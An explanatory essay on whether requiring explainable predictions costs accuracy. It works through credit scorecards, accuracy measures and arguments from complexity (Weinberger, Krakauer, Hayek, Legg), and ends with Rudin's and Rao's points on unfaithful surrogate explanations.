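# Does requiring explanations make predictions less accurate, and is the requirement a bias?

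## What counts as an explanation, as accuracy and as a bias

An explanation requirement is a rule or habit of accepting a prediction only if it comes with an account a person can understand. Lenders work under such rules by law, and doctors, judges and scientists often follow them by custom. The requirement is appealing because someone who knows the grounds for a prediction can check or contest it. But some outcomes may depend on too many entangled causes for a person to follow any account of them. Anyone who insists on an account in such a case may have to choose between a worse prediction and a false explanation. How often this happens, and whether it makes the requirement a bias, depends largely on what "explanation", "accuracy" and "bias" mean, and both critics and defenders of the requirement use these words loosely.

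### A loan decision

Lending shows the difficulty on a small scale. Under Regulation B, a federal rule, a US lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons or disclose the applicant's right to obtain them (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*). Partly because customers can ask for reasons, lenders still rely on scorecards, which are tables of points to add up for facts about an applicant. Scorecards also appeal to lenders because auditors already know how to read the statistics behind them and staff can monitor them one variable at a time, according to Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*.

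*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) includes a ten-line scorecard that estimates a customer's risk of default. The scorecard is based on 10,459 home-equity credit records that the American credit-scoring company FICO released.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| External risk estimate of 79 or lower | +2 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or lower | +2 |
| External risk estimate of 63 or lower | +1 |
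| Credit accounts 59 months old or less, on average | +2 |
| 13 satisfactory accounts or fewer | +2 |
| 95% of accounts or fewer free of late payments | +1 |
| 46% of accounts or fewer are instalment loans | −1 |
| Last credit inquiry 0 months ago, or value missing | +2 |
| Date of last credit inquiry missing | −5 |
| Revolving balance at 37% of the limit or less | −2 |

Take an applicant with an external risk estimate of 68, accounts 50 months old on average, 20 satisfactory accounts, no late payments, 40% instalment loans, an inquiry three months ago and a balance at 30% of the limit. The points are 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 3, which the card converts to a risk of 50.0%. With a balance at 60% of the limit the total would be 5 and the risk 65.8%. The lender can tell the applicant exactly that. (Three of the ten lines do rest on a risk estimate from outside, so a person can follow the addition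 without knowing where one of its main ingredients came from.)

Suppose the lender could buy a more accurate model, such as gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors the earlier ones left. In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) compared boosted trees with their own points score, which people can compute by hand, on the same FICO records. The trees reached 0.801 on a common measure of accuracy, and the points score reached 0.776.

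The scorecard is an interpretable model, which means a person can follow how it works. The trees are a black box, a predictor whose workings people cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the term both to functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps secret. Secrecy doesn't make a predictor more accurate, except where publishing the formula would teach people to game it. The complicated kind raises the question of whether requiring a predictor that people can understand reduces accuracy. The accuracy loss is the difference in accuracy between the best available predictor of any kind and the best available explainable one.

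### Four requirements under one name

A customer, a regulator and a scientist may all ask for an explanation and want different things.

A lender could require the predictor itself to be simple enough to follow. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an article on the many uses of the word, gives a strict version: a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The ten-line card passes this test. Size matters more than type here, since a scorecard with thousands of lines would fail, and a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, offers two looser tests, which are how well a person can understand the cause of a decision and how consistently a person can predict the model's result. A predictor can do well on the second of these and badly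 on the first. For example, a loan officer who has seen enough refusals might predict the trees' output fairly well without knowing how the trees arrive at it. Any of these tests limits which predictors the lender can use, so it can directly reduce accuracy.

Regulation B is less demanding. The reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually scored, but the lender can work them out after computing the score, by running a separate procedure that divides it among the applicant's characteristics. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that this kind of after-the-fact explanation does not change predictive performance. The explanation may not be faithful, however, meaning that it may not correctly describe how the prediction was made.

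When a loan officer decides without a model, the officer must give the reasons. Those reasons may also be after-the-fact explanations, because people may decide by one process and explain by another. But unlike a model, a person who expects to give reasons may judge differently from the start, so requiring an explanation can change the prediction even when nobody has restricted the choice of predictor.

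Scientists sometimes want to know the mechanism behind a result before they believe it. Grote and Buchholz (2025), in *Shaking up the dogma*, discuss AlphaFold, a machine-learning system that predicts protein structures. They think researchers are far from understanding how proteins fold, so a strict demand for a mechanism would have kept scientists from using AlphaFold's predictions. Biologists can instead treat the predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment.

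Lenders face a mild version of this demand. European banking supervisors want business experts to vet the rationale for each risk factor, and a factor that behaves oddly is hard to defend. Bücker and colleagues found such a factor in the FICO records. The default rate did not rise or fall steadily with the number of months since an applicant's last delinquency, but the rules of FICO's modelling contest required a steady relation, so they merged two of the bands of months by hand. The merger lost information if the irregularity was real, but did no harm and may have helped if it was noise.

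A finding about one of these demands may not apply to another. Evidence that scorecards predict worse than boosted trees is an argument against requiring simple predictors, but not against a law that lets the lender use the trees and explain each refusal afterwards.

### Explaining the predictor and explaining the world

A clear account of how a predictor works can still be a poor account of how the world works, and Rudin warns that the word "explanation" makes the two easy to confuse. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight is easy to read, but it doesn't show how vaccination affects the risk of flu.

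Credit refusals have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit-bureau records and examined an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency accounted for the largest part of the gap in scores. They then kept the model and the applicant's record the same, but compared the applicant with people who had passed, had more similar delinquency histories, and used 27% of their credit on average. In this comparison, credit use accounted for the largest part of the gap.

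What credit use indicates about default is a separate matter. In their numerical illustration, applicants who are alike in every other respect default 10% of the time, and learning one applicant's revolving balance raises the estimate to 20%. The odds of default rise from one defaulter for every nine repayers to one for every four, which is a 2.25-fold increase. That multiplier measures the information the balance adds once the lender knows everything else. It does not show that paying down the balance would make the applicant a safer borrower. An applicant who asks why the bank refused can therefore get a true answer about the score without learning what causes people to default.

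### Measuring accuracy

Predictive accuracy is how often, or how closely, predictions match outcomes in cases not used to build the predictor. The cases must be new because a flexible enough predictor can reproduce the data it was built from perfectly and still predict new cases badly. Grote and Buchholz formalize accuracy in the usual way, as the average loss over new cases, where loss is the distance between a prediction and the true value. Other measures score that distance differently, or score how well the predictor ranks cases.

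Three measures of accuracy are very common, and five imaginary loan applicants are enough to calculate each one. The predictor gave default risks of 80% and 40% to the two applicants who later defaulted, and 60%, 20% and 10% to the three who repaid.

The error rate is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are wrong. If the lender predicts default whenever the risk is above 50%, it is wrong about the defaulter given a 40% risk and the repayer given a 60% risk. Two errors in five predictions make an error rate of 0.40.

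AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer. The predictor orders five of the six such pairs here correctly and gets one wrong, giving the defaulter a 40% risk and the repayer 60%, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Coin-tossing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. The FICO AUCs of 0.801 for the boosted trees and 0.776 for the hand-computed points mean that, in a thousand pairs of one bad and one good payer, the trees order about 25 more correctly than the points do.

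The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. Here it is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.162. Lower is better, and a predictor that gave everyone a 50% risk would score 0.25.

The same change in predictions can worsen one measure and leave others unchanged. Halving all five predicted risks keeps the ranking the same, so the AUC is still 0.83. The error rate is still 0.40, since the lender now clears everybody and misses both defaulters. But the Brier score worsens to 0.22, because the predicted risks are now much too low for the people who default.

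Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, added a correction from boosted trees to a scorecard and tested the combination on East African survey data to predict who owns a bank account. AUC rose by only 0.015, to 0.869, while the Brier score improved from 0.158 to 0.085. Some of the improvement in the Brier score probably didn't require giving up any transparency. The scorecard's fitting procedure weighted the two outcomes equally, which distorts probabilities when one outcome is rarer, and the combined model got a final adjustment that corrects such distortions. A lender could make the same adjustment to a plain scorecard and keep it readable.

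### What would make it a trade-off

Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. First, the two aims must conflict, so that nobody can satisfy both at once. Second, the choice between them must be hard, meaning that each option is better than the other in some relevant respect. A gap between two models is therefore not enough to prove a trade-off, though people often speak as if it were. If a scorecard predicted as well as the trees, the lender could achieve both aims and there would be no conflict. If one aim plainly mattered more, there would be a conflict but no hard choice. They see AlphaFold this way, since accurate prediction takes priority there for now.

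Grote and Buchholz also say they know of no proof that the trade-off exists, though philosophers and computer scientists often take it for granted. They contrast this with fairness, where a 2016 theorem shows that certain statistical measures of fair treatment are incompatible. A similar theorem for interpretability would need an exact definition of the term, but its meaning varies from field to field. They then assume for the sake of argument that the trade-off is real.

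Even without a proof, researchers can find that the best scorecard yet built for a set of records ranks people less accurately than the best collection of trees. A proof would add a reason to think that no better scorecard can be found. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, claim that for some real-world tasks, increasing a model's performance necessarily decreases its explainability, and vice versa. This covers only some tasks, but "necessarily" makes it a strong claim. Read literally, it is compatible with the position of Rudin, the best-known opponent of the idea, who denies that a trade-off must always occur and allows that a few applications might need a black box, but reports never having met one.

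Results on the FICO records show that the effect on accuracy depends heavily on how strict the requirement for an explanation is. FICO had asked contestants to build a black box and explain it. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a contest entry that used an interpretable model instead, and concludes that such models need not compromise accuracy in lending. Yet in the comparison by Georgantas and Richiardi, the points score trailed the boosted trees by 0.025, and ordinary logistic regression, a weighted sum with decimal weights that few people would want to add up by hand, trailed by 0.012. These results can be reconciled because the contest team did not aim for a short model. A lender who wants ten lines and whole numbers may well lose accuracy, while one who wants only to be able to inspect every part of the calculation may lose little or none.

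### Three senses of bias

Someone who calls the explanation requirement a bias could mean any of these:

- a statistical restriction: the requirement rules out some predictors, and the best of those that remain is wrong in a systematic way however much data there is (its approximation error);
- an error of judgement: people give explained predictions more credence than the evidence warrants, or unexplained ones less;
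- an unequal standard: people demand explanations from machines that they do not demand from human experts.

Calling something a bias in the statistical sense is not a criticism. Liu and colleagues use the term this way when they describe a common but poor way to make a scorecard, which is to penalise large weights until most of them reach zero. The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, and this shrinkage is the bias. Rounding then distorts the weights further, for example by turning 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A lender may knowingly accept some restriction on its model, because the law requires it or because simple models can have less estimation error when records are few, without making an error of judgement. Conversely, if a scorecard and a black box predict equally well, a manager who believes the scorecard is more accurate because it is easier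 to follow has made an error of judgement, but the bank's predictions are no worse.

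## The argument that complex causes defeat explanation

Some critics of the explanation requirement do not start by comparing scorecards with boosted trees. They start from the entangled causes of the outcome itself, and their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many outcomes depend on a very large number of causes that interact.
2. A predictor of such an outcome can be accurate only if it reflects much of that complexity.
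3. People can follow only short accounts.
4. So, for such outcomes, an account that people can follow either belongs to a less accurate predictor or misdescribes the accurate one.

The argument requires causes that interact as well as being numerous. Causes interact when the effect of one depends on the others, as when a high card balance is more dangerous for a borrower with an unstable income. Suppose a lender knows twenty yes-or-no facts about each borrower. If each fact adds a fixed amount to the risk, twenty-one numbers describe the whole pattern, one for each fact and one for the starting level. A long list of this kind is tedious to read, but a person can understand how it works. If every combination of facts can have its own effect, the lender may need a number for each of the 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations.

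The conclusion also applies only to outcomes that fit the premises, and the argument includes no test for identifying them. Someone could accept every step and still doubt that the conclusion applies to loan defaults.

### Weinberger on machines made stupid

David Weinberger, a former philosophy professor who writes about technology, made the argument in a 2018 opinion piece for the magazine Wired, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*. The news site Quartz quotes a longer version, in which he comes close to stating the second and third premises. Weinberger writes that when people build a model, they limit the variables to a set small enough for their minds to handle. Machine learning can produce models that predict medical conditions accurately but "cannot be reduced enough for humans to understand or to explain them". Simplifying such a model until a person could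 follow it would remove the complexity and nuance that made it worth using, which is what he means by making AI "artificially stupid".

Weinberger (2018), in *The search for explanations*, argues that explanations seem to work so well in ordinary life because they usually pick out one unusual fact and ignore everything else. A driver with a flat tyre blames the nail, because without it the tyre would have been fine. But the tyre would also have been fine if manufacturers made tyres harder than iron, or if the driver had stayed at home. People mention the nail because nails in tyres are unusual, and they mostly want explanations for things that aren't normal. Weinberger then imagines a diagnostic system that has learned to predict a 73% chance of a heart attack within five years from a particular combination of thousands of variables. Changing any one variable might barely move the percentage,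 so the patient's record may contain no single fact that explains the risk as the nail explains the flat tyre.

The lack of a main cause in Weinberger's example is a problem for explanations that name one cause, but there are other kinds of explanation. If the thousands of variables simply added up, a doctor could sort them into groups and tell the patient that blood tests account for most of the risk and family history for much of the rest, even though no single variable mattered much. Grouping fails when the effect of one group depends heavily on the details of the others, and the example doesn't show whether that is so.

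Weinberger took the position further in a later essay, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Learn from machine learning* (2021), which calls the inexplicability of these models "not a drawback but a truth". Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, traces the demand for explanations to a Western picture of the world as something for people to control, with explanations as the levers. In that picture, anything inexplicable looks like a failure. He may well be right about where the demand comes from, but its origin has no bearing on whether a good explanation is available in a given case. People can also have sound reasons to want the control that an explanation gives them.

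Weinberger still accepts regulation. According to Quartz, he wants the public to decide what a system should optimise, such as how a self-driving car should weigh speed against safety, and to judge the system by its overall results. Regulators could do this without knowing how the network works internally. They would learn whether a lender's model performs well across all its customers, but a customer who was refused a loan would still be given no reasons that they could contest.

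### A trillion parameters and two protein clusters

In another example, a program advises a bank to lend a customer called Steve at most $14,200. It has processed terabytes of data about him, including his browsing, his purchases and video of his visits to the bank, along with the repayment histories of millions of similar people. Steve asks why that is the limit. The true answer is that about 315 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) played a significant role, and he could not understand that role without understanding nearly 700 billion others. He could perhaps do so in ten or twenty years, but by then he would have retrained his brain to work like an automated risk analyst. *A parable of explainability*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, comments that no fundamental rule of the universe makes credit risk easy for humans to understand, and that clever theories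 almost never have predictive power by themselves.

The first comment is right, but the example assumes the point in dispute by stipulating that hundreds of billions of parameters matter. A parameter count measures the size of the model somebody trained, which may be far larger than the smallest model that would predict as well. The points score trailed the boosted trees only slightly on the FICO records, but this doesn't refute the example, because those records contain no video or browsing history, which a scorecard could make little use of. Steve's bank would have to try doing without the trillion parameters to find out whether it needs them.

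A second thought experiment concerns a program that uses two protein clusters to identify cancerous cells in microscope images. Cluster A identifies them with an AUC of 0.99 and cluster B with an AUC of 0.989, and almost every cancerous cell that has one also has the other. B looks big, black and ugly, as people expect cancer to look, while A looks harmless even to the most skilled oncologist. The program's after-the-fact explanation gives A 51% of the credit for a diagnosis and B 49%. A reviewer finds this implausible and asks the engineers to give B more weight. Doing so makes the program slightly worse, though even relying on B alone would misrank only about one more pair in a thousand. According to the argument, anyone who objects to losing even that much should object more strongly to losing an unknown amount of accuracy for explainability in general.

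A good reply is that the program in the story is explainable. Its developers can point to cluster A and show that cells with the cluster are more often cancerous. The reviewer objects because this explanation is surprising. So the thought experiment gives a reason not to reject explanations that clash with intuition, and a hospital could accept that while still insisting on a model it can understand. Two protein clusters are also not complex, so the story is odd support for an argument from complexity.

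The practical version of the argument is harder to dismiss. A team has limited time and computing power, and whatever it uses to make a model explainable it can't use to make the model more accurate. This is true even when an accurate, simple model exists, because someone has to find it. But requiring an explanation doesn't always reduce accuracy overall, since a simpler model sometimes predicts new cases better when the data are noisy.

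### Prediction without understanding, and the reverse

The most modest claim in this area is that prediction doesn't require understanding. Lin (2015) defends it for the prediction of human behaviour by distinguishing better science from better engineering. Lin argues that if developers want a product that scores higher on a well-defined measure, they should use whatever raises the score. Similarly, doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. A person can agree with this and still deny that understanding ever requires giving up accuracy.

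David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, makes the bolder claim that the link between understanding and prediction "no longer holds true" in an age of big data. The claim comes from "At the limits of thought", a 2020 essay that Mind Matters' *Will Ideas or Algorithms Rule Science Tomorrow?* (2020) quotes at length. Physics dealt with atoms, light and forces, which he regards as the easy subjects. Scientists are now turning to cells, brains, markets and climates. Studies of genomic data, for instance, can link a disease to thousands of potentially important factors, and algorithms often make correct predictions from such data in ways that people find nearly impossible to reconstruct.

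Krakauer (2023), in *Unifying complexity science and machine learning*, offers a reason for the difference. In 1960 the physicist Eugene Wigner remarked on how unreasonably well mathematics describes nature. Krakauer thinks the opposite holds for living and social systems, where few short theories come close to the precision of physics. These systems obey the laws of physics, but the laws allow many outcomes, and which one occurs depends on historical accidents that later developments build on. For example, physics permits driving on either side of the road, but once a country has chosen a side, every car and junction depends on the choice. Predicting such a system requires knowing the accidents as well as the laws, and there may be a great many accidents. Krakauer cites Richard Feynman's comparison of the physical world to a chess game, in which an observer who knew every rule might still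 not understand a particular move.

This is probably the best support for the first two premises, because it gives a reason why biology and economics should be harder to summarise than planetary orbits. But it is a broad contrast between fields, and some biological outcomes have one overwhelming cause. An accident of history can also be stated briefly, as the driving example shows.

The economist Friedrich Hayek reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same kinds of system. In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), he argued that scientists can often explain the principle on which a complex system works even though they cannot predict its details. Evolution by natural selection is a standard example. A biologist can explain how bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic and predict that heavy use of the drug will tend to spread resistance, but cannot name the mutation that will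 appear in a given hospital next year. Hayek called this kind of general forecast a pattern prediction.

Weimer (2020), building on Hayek, agrees with the critics of explanation that an adequate model of a highly complex process is itself complex and does not make the process easier to understand. But he argues that people can understand how the parts interact to produce the kinds of outcome they observe, even though nobody can specify or predict the particular outcome. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* distinguishes two obstacles to full explanation in Hayek's account. The first is a shortage of data, since nobody could hope to measure everything a full model of an economy would need. The second is that the theory itself may be underspecified, so that even complete data would not yield a full explanation.

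Machine learning has reduced the first obstacle in some areas. A lender with millions of repayment records can estimate an individual's risk fairly well without a theory of that person's finances, which Hayek's account would not lead us to expect. The second obstacle remains, because fitting a model to more records doesn't supply the missing theory.

Hayek's picture also shows a gap in the argument's conclusion. The biologist's account of resistance is short and true, yet it neither belongs to a less accurate predictor of individual mutations nor misdescribes an accurate one, because it doesn't describe a predictor. The conclusion holds only if "account" means an account of how a particular predictor produced a particular result. A refused borrower wants that kind of account, but a scientist may be content with the principle.

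### Whether an accurate predictor has to be complex

The second premise resembles a theorem. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that sufficiently powerful general predictors must be complex. (Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.)

The theorem concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that takes the sequence so far and predicts the next symbol. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, every prediction is correct. Legg allows predictors unlimited data, memory and time.

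For any predictor, there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time, because each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and afterwards repeats the previous symbol. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. Its next guess is 1, so the second symbol is 0. The result is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is a very simple sequence. A program that generates such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to flip each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

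Now suppose a predictor *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It cannot learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must have complexity greater than *n*. And since the sequence is at most slightly more complex than *p*, the predictor must have a complexity of about *n* or more:

K(*p*) > *n* − *c*

Here K(*p*) is the length of the shortest program for the predictor and *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n*. Legg also shows that a predictor only a little longer than *n* bits is enough, so the limit is nearly exact.

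The theorem is about predictors that succeed on *every* sequence up to some complexity. A bank only needs to predict repayments, and a worst-case result about all possible sequences doesn't establish whether repayments are among the hard ones. Legg's paper includes an extreme example of a complex sequence that is easy to predict. It consists of a random string of any length followed by 0s for ever. The sequence is as complex as the string, yet a predictor that always guesses 0 succeeds on it, because it makes no errors once the string ends.

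Legg also proves that, however large *n* is, there is a sequence that no predictor shorter than *n* can learn. This theorem looks more threatening because it is about single sequences, but Legg then shows that such sequences are practically impossible to compute. If, from some point on, a program reaches the *k*th symbol in fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps, then one fixed, short predictor can learn the sequence. At the hundredth symbol, that limit is about 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

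This isn't good news for explanation, though, because people can't necessarily understand how a short program behaves. The short predictor runs every program up to a certain length for an enormous number of steps and copies the first one that matches the data. That recipe takes a minute to read, but nobody could follow what it does with a particular sequence.

Legg's measure also applies to the learning program, while the explanation requirement usually applies to the model it produces. The instructions for fitting boosted trees take up a page or two, but the resulting trees may fill a book. Krakauer sees the same contrast in nature. Natural selection is a simple process that produces immensely complicated genomes, much as reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, can produce immensely complicated networks. So even a proof that learning programs must be long would be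 little help in working out how large a model Steve's bank needs, and a short learning program doesn't mean the model will be small.

One of Legg's results could help the critics of explanation. Beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, mathematicians cannot prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even if it does. Developers of extremely general predictors would therefore have to rely on experiment. But this too is a limit on proofs of generality, and it doesn't prevent anyone from understanding a predictor built for one job.

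### Simple regularities from tangled causes

A bottle of air is a counterexample to the second premise if one reads it as a universal rule. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, which constantly collide with each other and with the walls. Each molecule's path depends on those of its neighbours. The pressure nevertheless follows a short law:

*P* = *NkT* / *V*

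*P* is the pressure, *N* the number of molecules, *T* the temperature above absolute zero, *V* the volume and *k* a constant of nature. If someone seals the bottle and warms it from 20°C to 50°C, *T* rises from 293 to 323 degrees, and *P* rises by the same proportion, about 10%.

Knowing the position and speed of every molecule would barely improve that prediction. The pressure is an average over a vast number of nearly independent impacts, and in such an average the deviations mostly cancel. Their relative size shrinks with the square root of the number of contributions, which for this bottle leaves a few parts in a trillion. (The law itself has larger errors than that, because real molecules attract each other slightly.)

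The example depends on the choice of question. No short law predicts where one molecule will be in a minute. Lending is similar. If a bank makes 10,000 loans and each has an independent 5% chance of default, it can expect 500 defaults, and the actual number will usually fall between about 456 and 544. The bank can predict the total closely with very little idea which borrowers will default. Predicting individual defaults is harder because the lender can't rely on averaging to simplify the problem.

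Averages also become less predictable when the parts move together. A recession affects many borrowers at once, so their misfortunes add up instead of cancelling out. Such strong dependence is common in markets and ecosystems, which is one reason to be careful about extending the lesson of the gas to them. Some complex systems are also so sensitive to small measurement errors that nobody can predict their details far ahead, but complicated predictors fail there too, so using a simple one sacrifices little accuracy.

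Entangled causes can also follow a short rule without cancelling out. A lamp with twenty switches, for example, could be wired so that flipping any switch turns the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. The effect of each switch then depends on the positions of all the others, which is as much interaction as twenty causes can have. A full table of the lamp's behaviour would have 1,048,576 rows. But if the lamp is off when every switch is down, one rule predicts it perfectly: the lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up. Someone with only a large model fitted to the table might predict the lamp just as well and never notice the rule.

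Krakauer hopes that researchers will find such sentences inside large models. He calls machine learning an algorithmic telescope, which gathers regularities that scientists can then condense into a theory with fewer quantities. In one example, researchers trained a neural network on the dynamics of dark matter and then extracted an algebraic law from it. In another, understanding directly improved accuracy, because networks that used the conservation laws of mechanics coped far better with larger systems of oscillators than networks that did not. Both results are encouraging, but they come from physics, where we should expect short laws if Krakauer's own argument is right. He also cites work that condenses images, speech and molecules into a few hidden quantities, but a small set of quantities is not yet a theory that a person can state.

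A short law can be useful even when it doesn't make predictions more accurate. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* suggests that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly but would never have discovered radio. This is a guess about an imaginary system, but accuracy on one kind of data is indeed a narrow test of what someone can do with a theory.

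### How much people can follow

The third premise is plainly true of one person in one sitting, but less clearly true of a group of people over several years. A full explanation of why anyone predicted the Higgs boson would require quantum mechanics, the standard model of particle physics and the statistics of collider experiments, and might take a member of the public six to twenty years to absorb. Few people ever absorb it, and many who work on the detectors rely on colleagues for the theory. People still say that physics is understood, meaning that specialists understand it and outsiders can see the results.

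By that standard, Steve's loan is explainable too. The example allowed ten or twenty years for learning to follow the model, about as long as it takes to train a physicist. The difference is that society will pay to train physicists, but nobody will spend two decades on a loan of $14,200. So the example supports the weaker claim that many explanations would take more work than they are worth, rather than the third premise. That claim is easier to believe about smaller matters, such as the best launch price for a brand of luxury sparkling water. Even there, an explanation might be worth the work if it also applied to other products.

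People can also understand more complex systems by working in levels. Suppose a machine has ten main parts, each with ten components, and each component has ten pieces. The machine has 1,000 pieces, but an engineer who takes it one level at a time never thinks about more than ten things at once. This works if the pieces mostly affect others in the same component. If any piece can affect any other, there are 499,500 pairs to consider, and the levels don't help. Krakauer thinks evolution tends to produce usable levels, since cells and nervous systems, seen from far enough away, consist of fairly simple units that combine into functions. Engineers have to look for such units in a trained network, and may not find any.

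They may also fail to recognise what they find. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that AI systems may come to express scientific knowledge in concepts that do not correspond to human ones. That would be a serious obstacle, though perhaps not a permanent one. Physicists work comfortably with quantum spin, which has no counterpart in everyday experience, because earlier physicists developed the concept and taught it to them.

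*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) concedes that explanation may never catch up with the growth of models. It argues that this is less of a problem than it seems, partly because models can be useful even when they and their explanations are incorrect. That is reasonable for someone who wants a working tool, but it will not satisfy anyone who needs an explanation to be faithful, such as an auditor looking for the source of an error.

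Dividing the work among specialists or into levels helps the auditor more than it helps Steve. A bank can employ one team to study the payment data and another to study the video, and together they may understand the model well enough to catch its mistakes. Steve will still get a paragraph or two, and will have to trust that the bank has fairly summarized what the teams know.

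## Whether a short explanation of a complex predictor can be honest

Steve might get a false explanation even if everyone at his bank means well. He can only follow a paragraph-long explanation, which leaves out nearly everything in the model. According to the argument from complexity, the paragraph must therefore misdescribe the model. That step needs support, because an explanation can leave things out without getting anything wrong, just as a road map can omit footpaths and still show the roads accurately.

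### A stand-in for the black box

Rudin offers the best-known support. Developers often explain a black box by building a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs, and then present the simple model's rules as the reasons for the black box's decisions. Rudin argues that such a stand-in can't match the original in every case. If it did, it would be equivalent to the original, and the bank could discard the black box and use the stand-in. A bank that still needs its black box must therefore have an explanation that is wrong somewhere. (Rudin would rather have lenders and courts use interpretable models from the start, which depends partly on a separate claim that these are usually as accurate.)

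The harm this does depends on which applications the errors affect. Suppose a bank's black box decides 1,000 applications, and a developer approximates it with a one-line rule that refuses anyone using more than half of their available credit. The rule and the black box agree on 900 applications.

| | Stand-in refuses | Stand-in approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box refuses | 240 | 60 | 300 |
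| Black box approves | 40 | 660 | 700 |

Most of the people who ask for reasons are among the 300 applicants the bank refused. The stand-in would have approved 60 of them, so it can't explain one refusal in five, even though it agrees with the black box 90% of the time overall. Rudin concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the explanations or, therefore, the black box. This conclusion is a little hasty, because the bank can run both models on every application, identify the 60 refusals the stand-in doesn't reproduce, and look for other reasons in those cases.

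The 240 refusals on which the models agree may be the bigger problem. Suppose the black box gives no weight to credit use and bases its refusals mainly on late payments. People who pay late also tend to use a lot of their credit, so the stand-in predicts these refusals correctly from credit use, even though credit use played no part in them. An applicant who believes the explanation and pays down a credit card will be refused again, and the bank could not have found the problem by comparing the two models' outputs on past applications.

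Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. Most programs of this kind use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a stand-in that uses race can reproduce many of the predictions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears not to be linear and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history. The scores could still disadvantage black defendants more than others, but that is a different complaint and may need a different remedy.

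Two models can be about equally accurate and still rely on different inputs. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared boosted trees with logistic regression on the FICO credit records. The trees got 72.3% of predictions right and the logistic regression 73.1%. The researchers shuffled one input at a time among the applicants and measured how much each model's loss grew. Shuffling the external risk estimate raised the loss by 18% for the trees and 2% for the logistic regression. Shuffling the share of revolving credit in use raised it by 3% for the trees and 23% for the logistic regression. The models were trained separately, so neither was built to imitate the other. But a developer who used the logistic regression to explain the trees because their accuracy was similar could easily name the wrong main factor.

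### A theorem about simpler copies

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a formal version of the point that a simpler stand-in must be wrong somewhere. Like Legg, Rao measures complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that does the job. Call the model *f* and the explanation *g*. The theorem says that if

K(*g*) < K(*f*) − *c*

then there is at least one input for which *f* and *g* give different outputs. Here *c* is a constant that depends only on the choice of programming language. The proof takes two steps. If *f* and *g* agreed on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. But then *f* would have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is impossible.

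The theorem is correct but establishes little about loans. Rao defines an explanation as a function that gives an output for every possible input, so the theorem is about stand-ins for a whole model. The input on which a stand-in and the model differ might also be one that no bank will ever see, such as a 19-year-old with forty years of credit history. Rao distinguishes an explanation's worst error on any input from its average error over the inputs that occur in practice. A stand-in that failed only on such an impossible input would have some worst-case error but no average error.

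The shortest program for a model can also be far shorter than the model's size suggests. Suppose somebody trains a network with a million weights until it reproduces the lamp with twenty switches perfectly. The shortest program for the network is then at most as long as the rule about odd numbers of switches, so the theorem allows a one-sentence explanation that is right every time. No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program, so a bank can't use the theorem to find out whether its own model has such an explanation.

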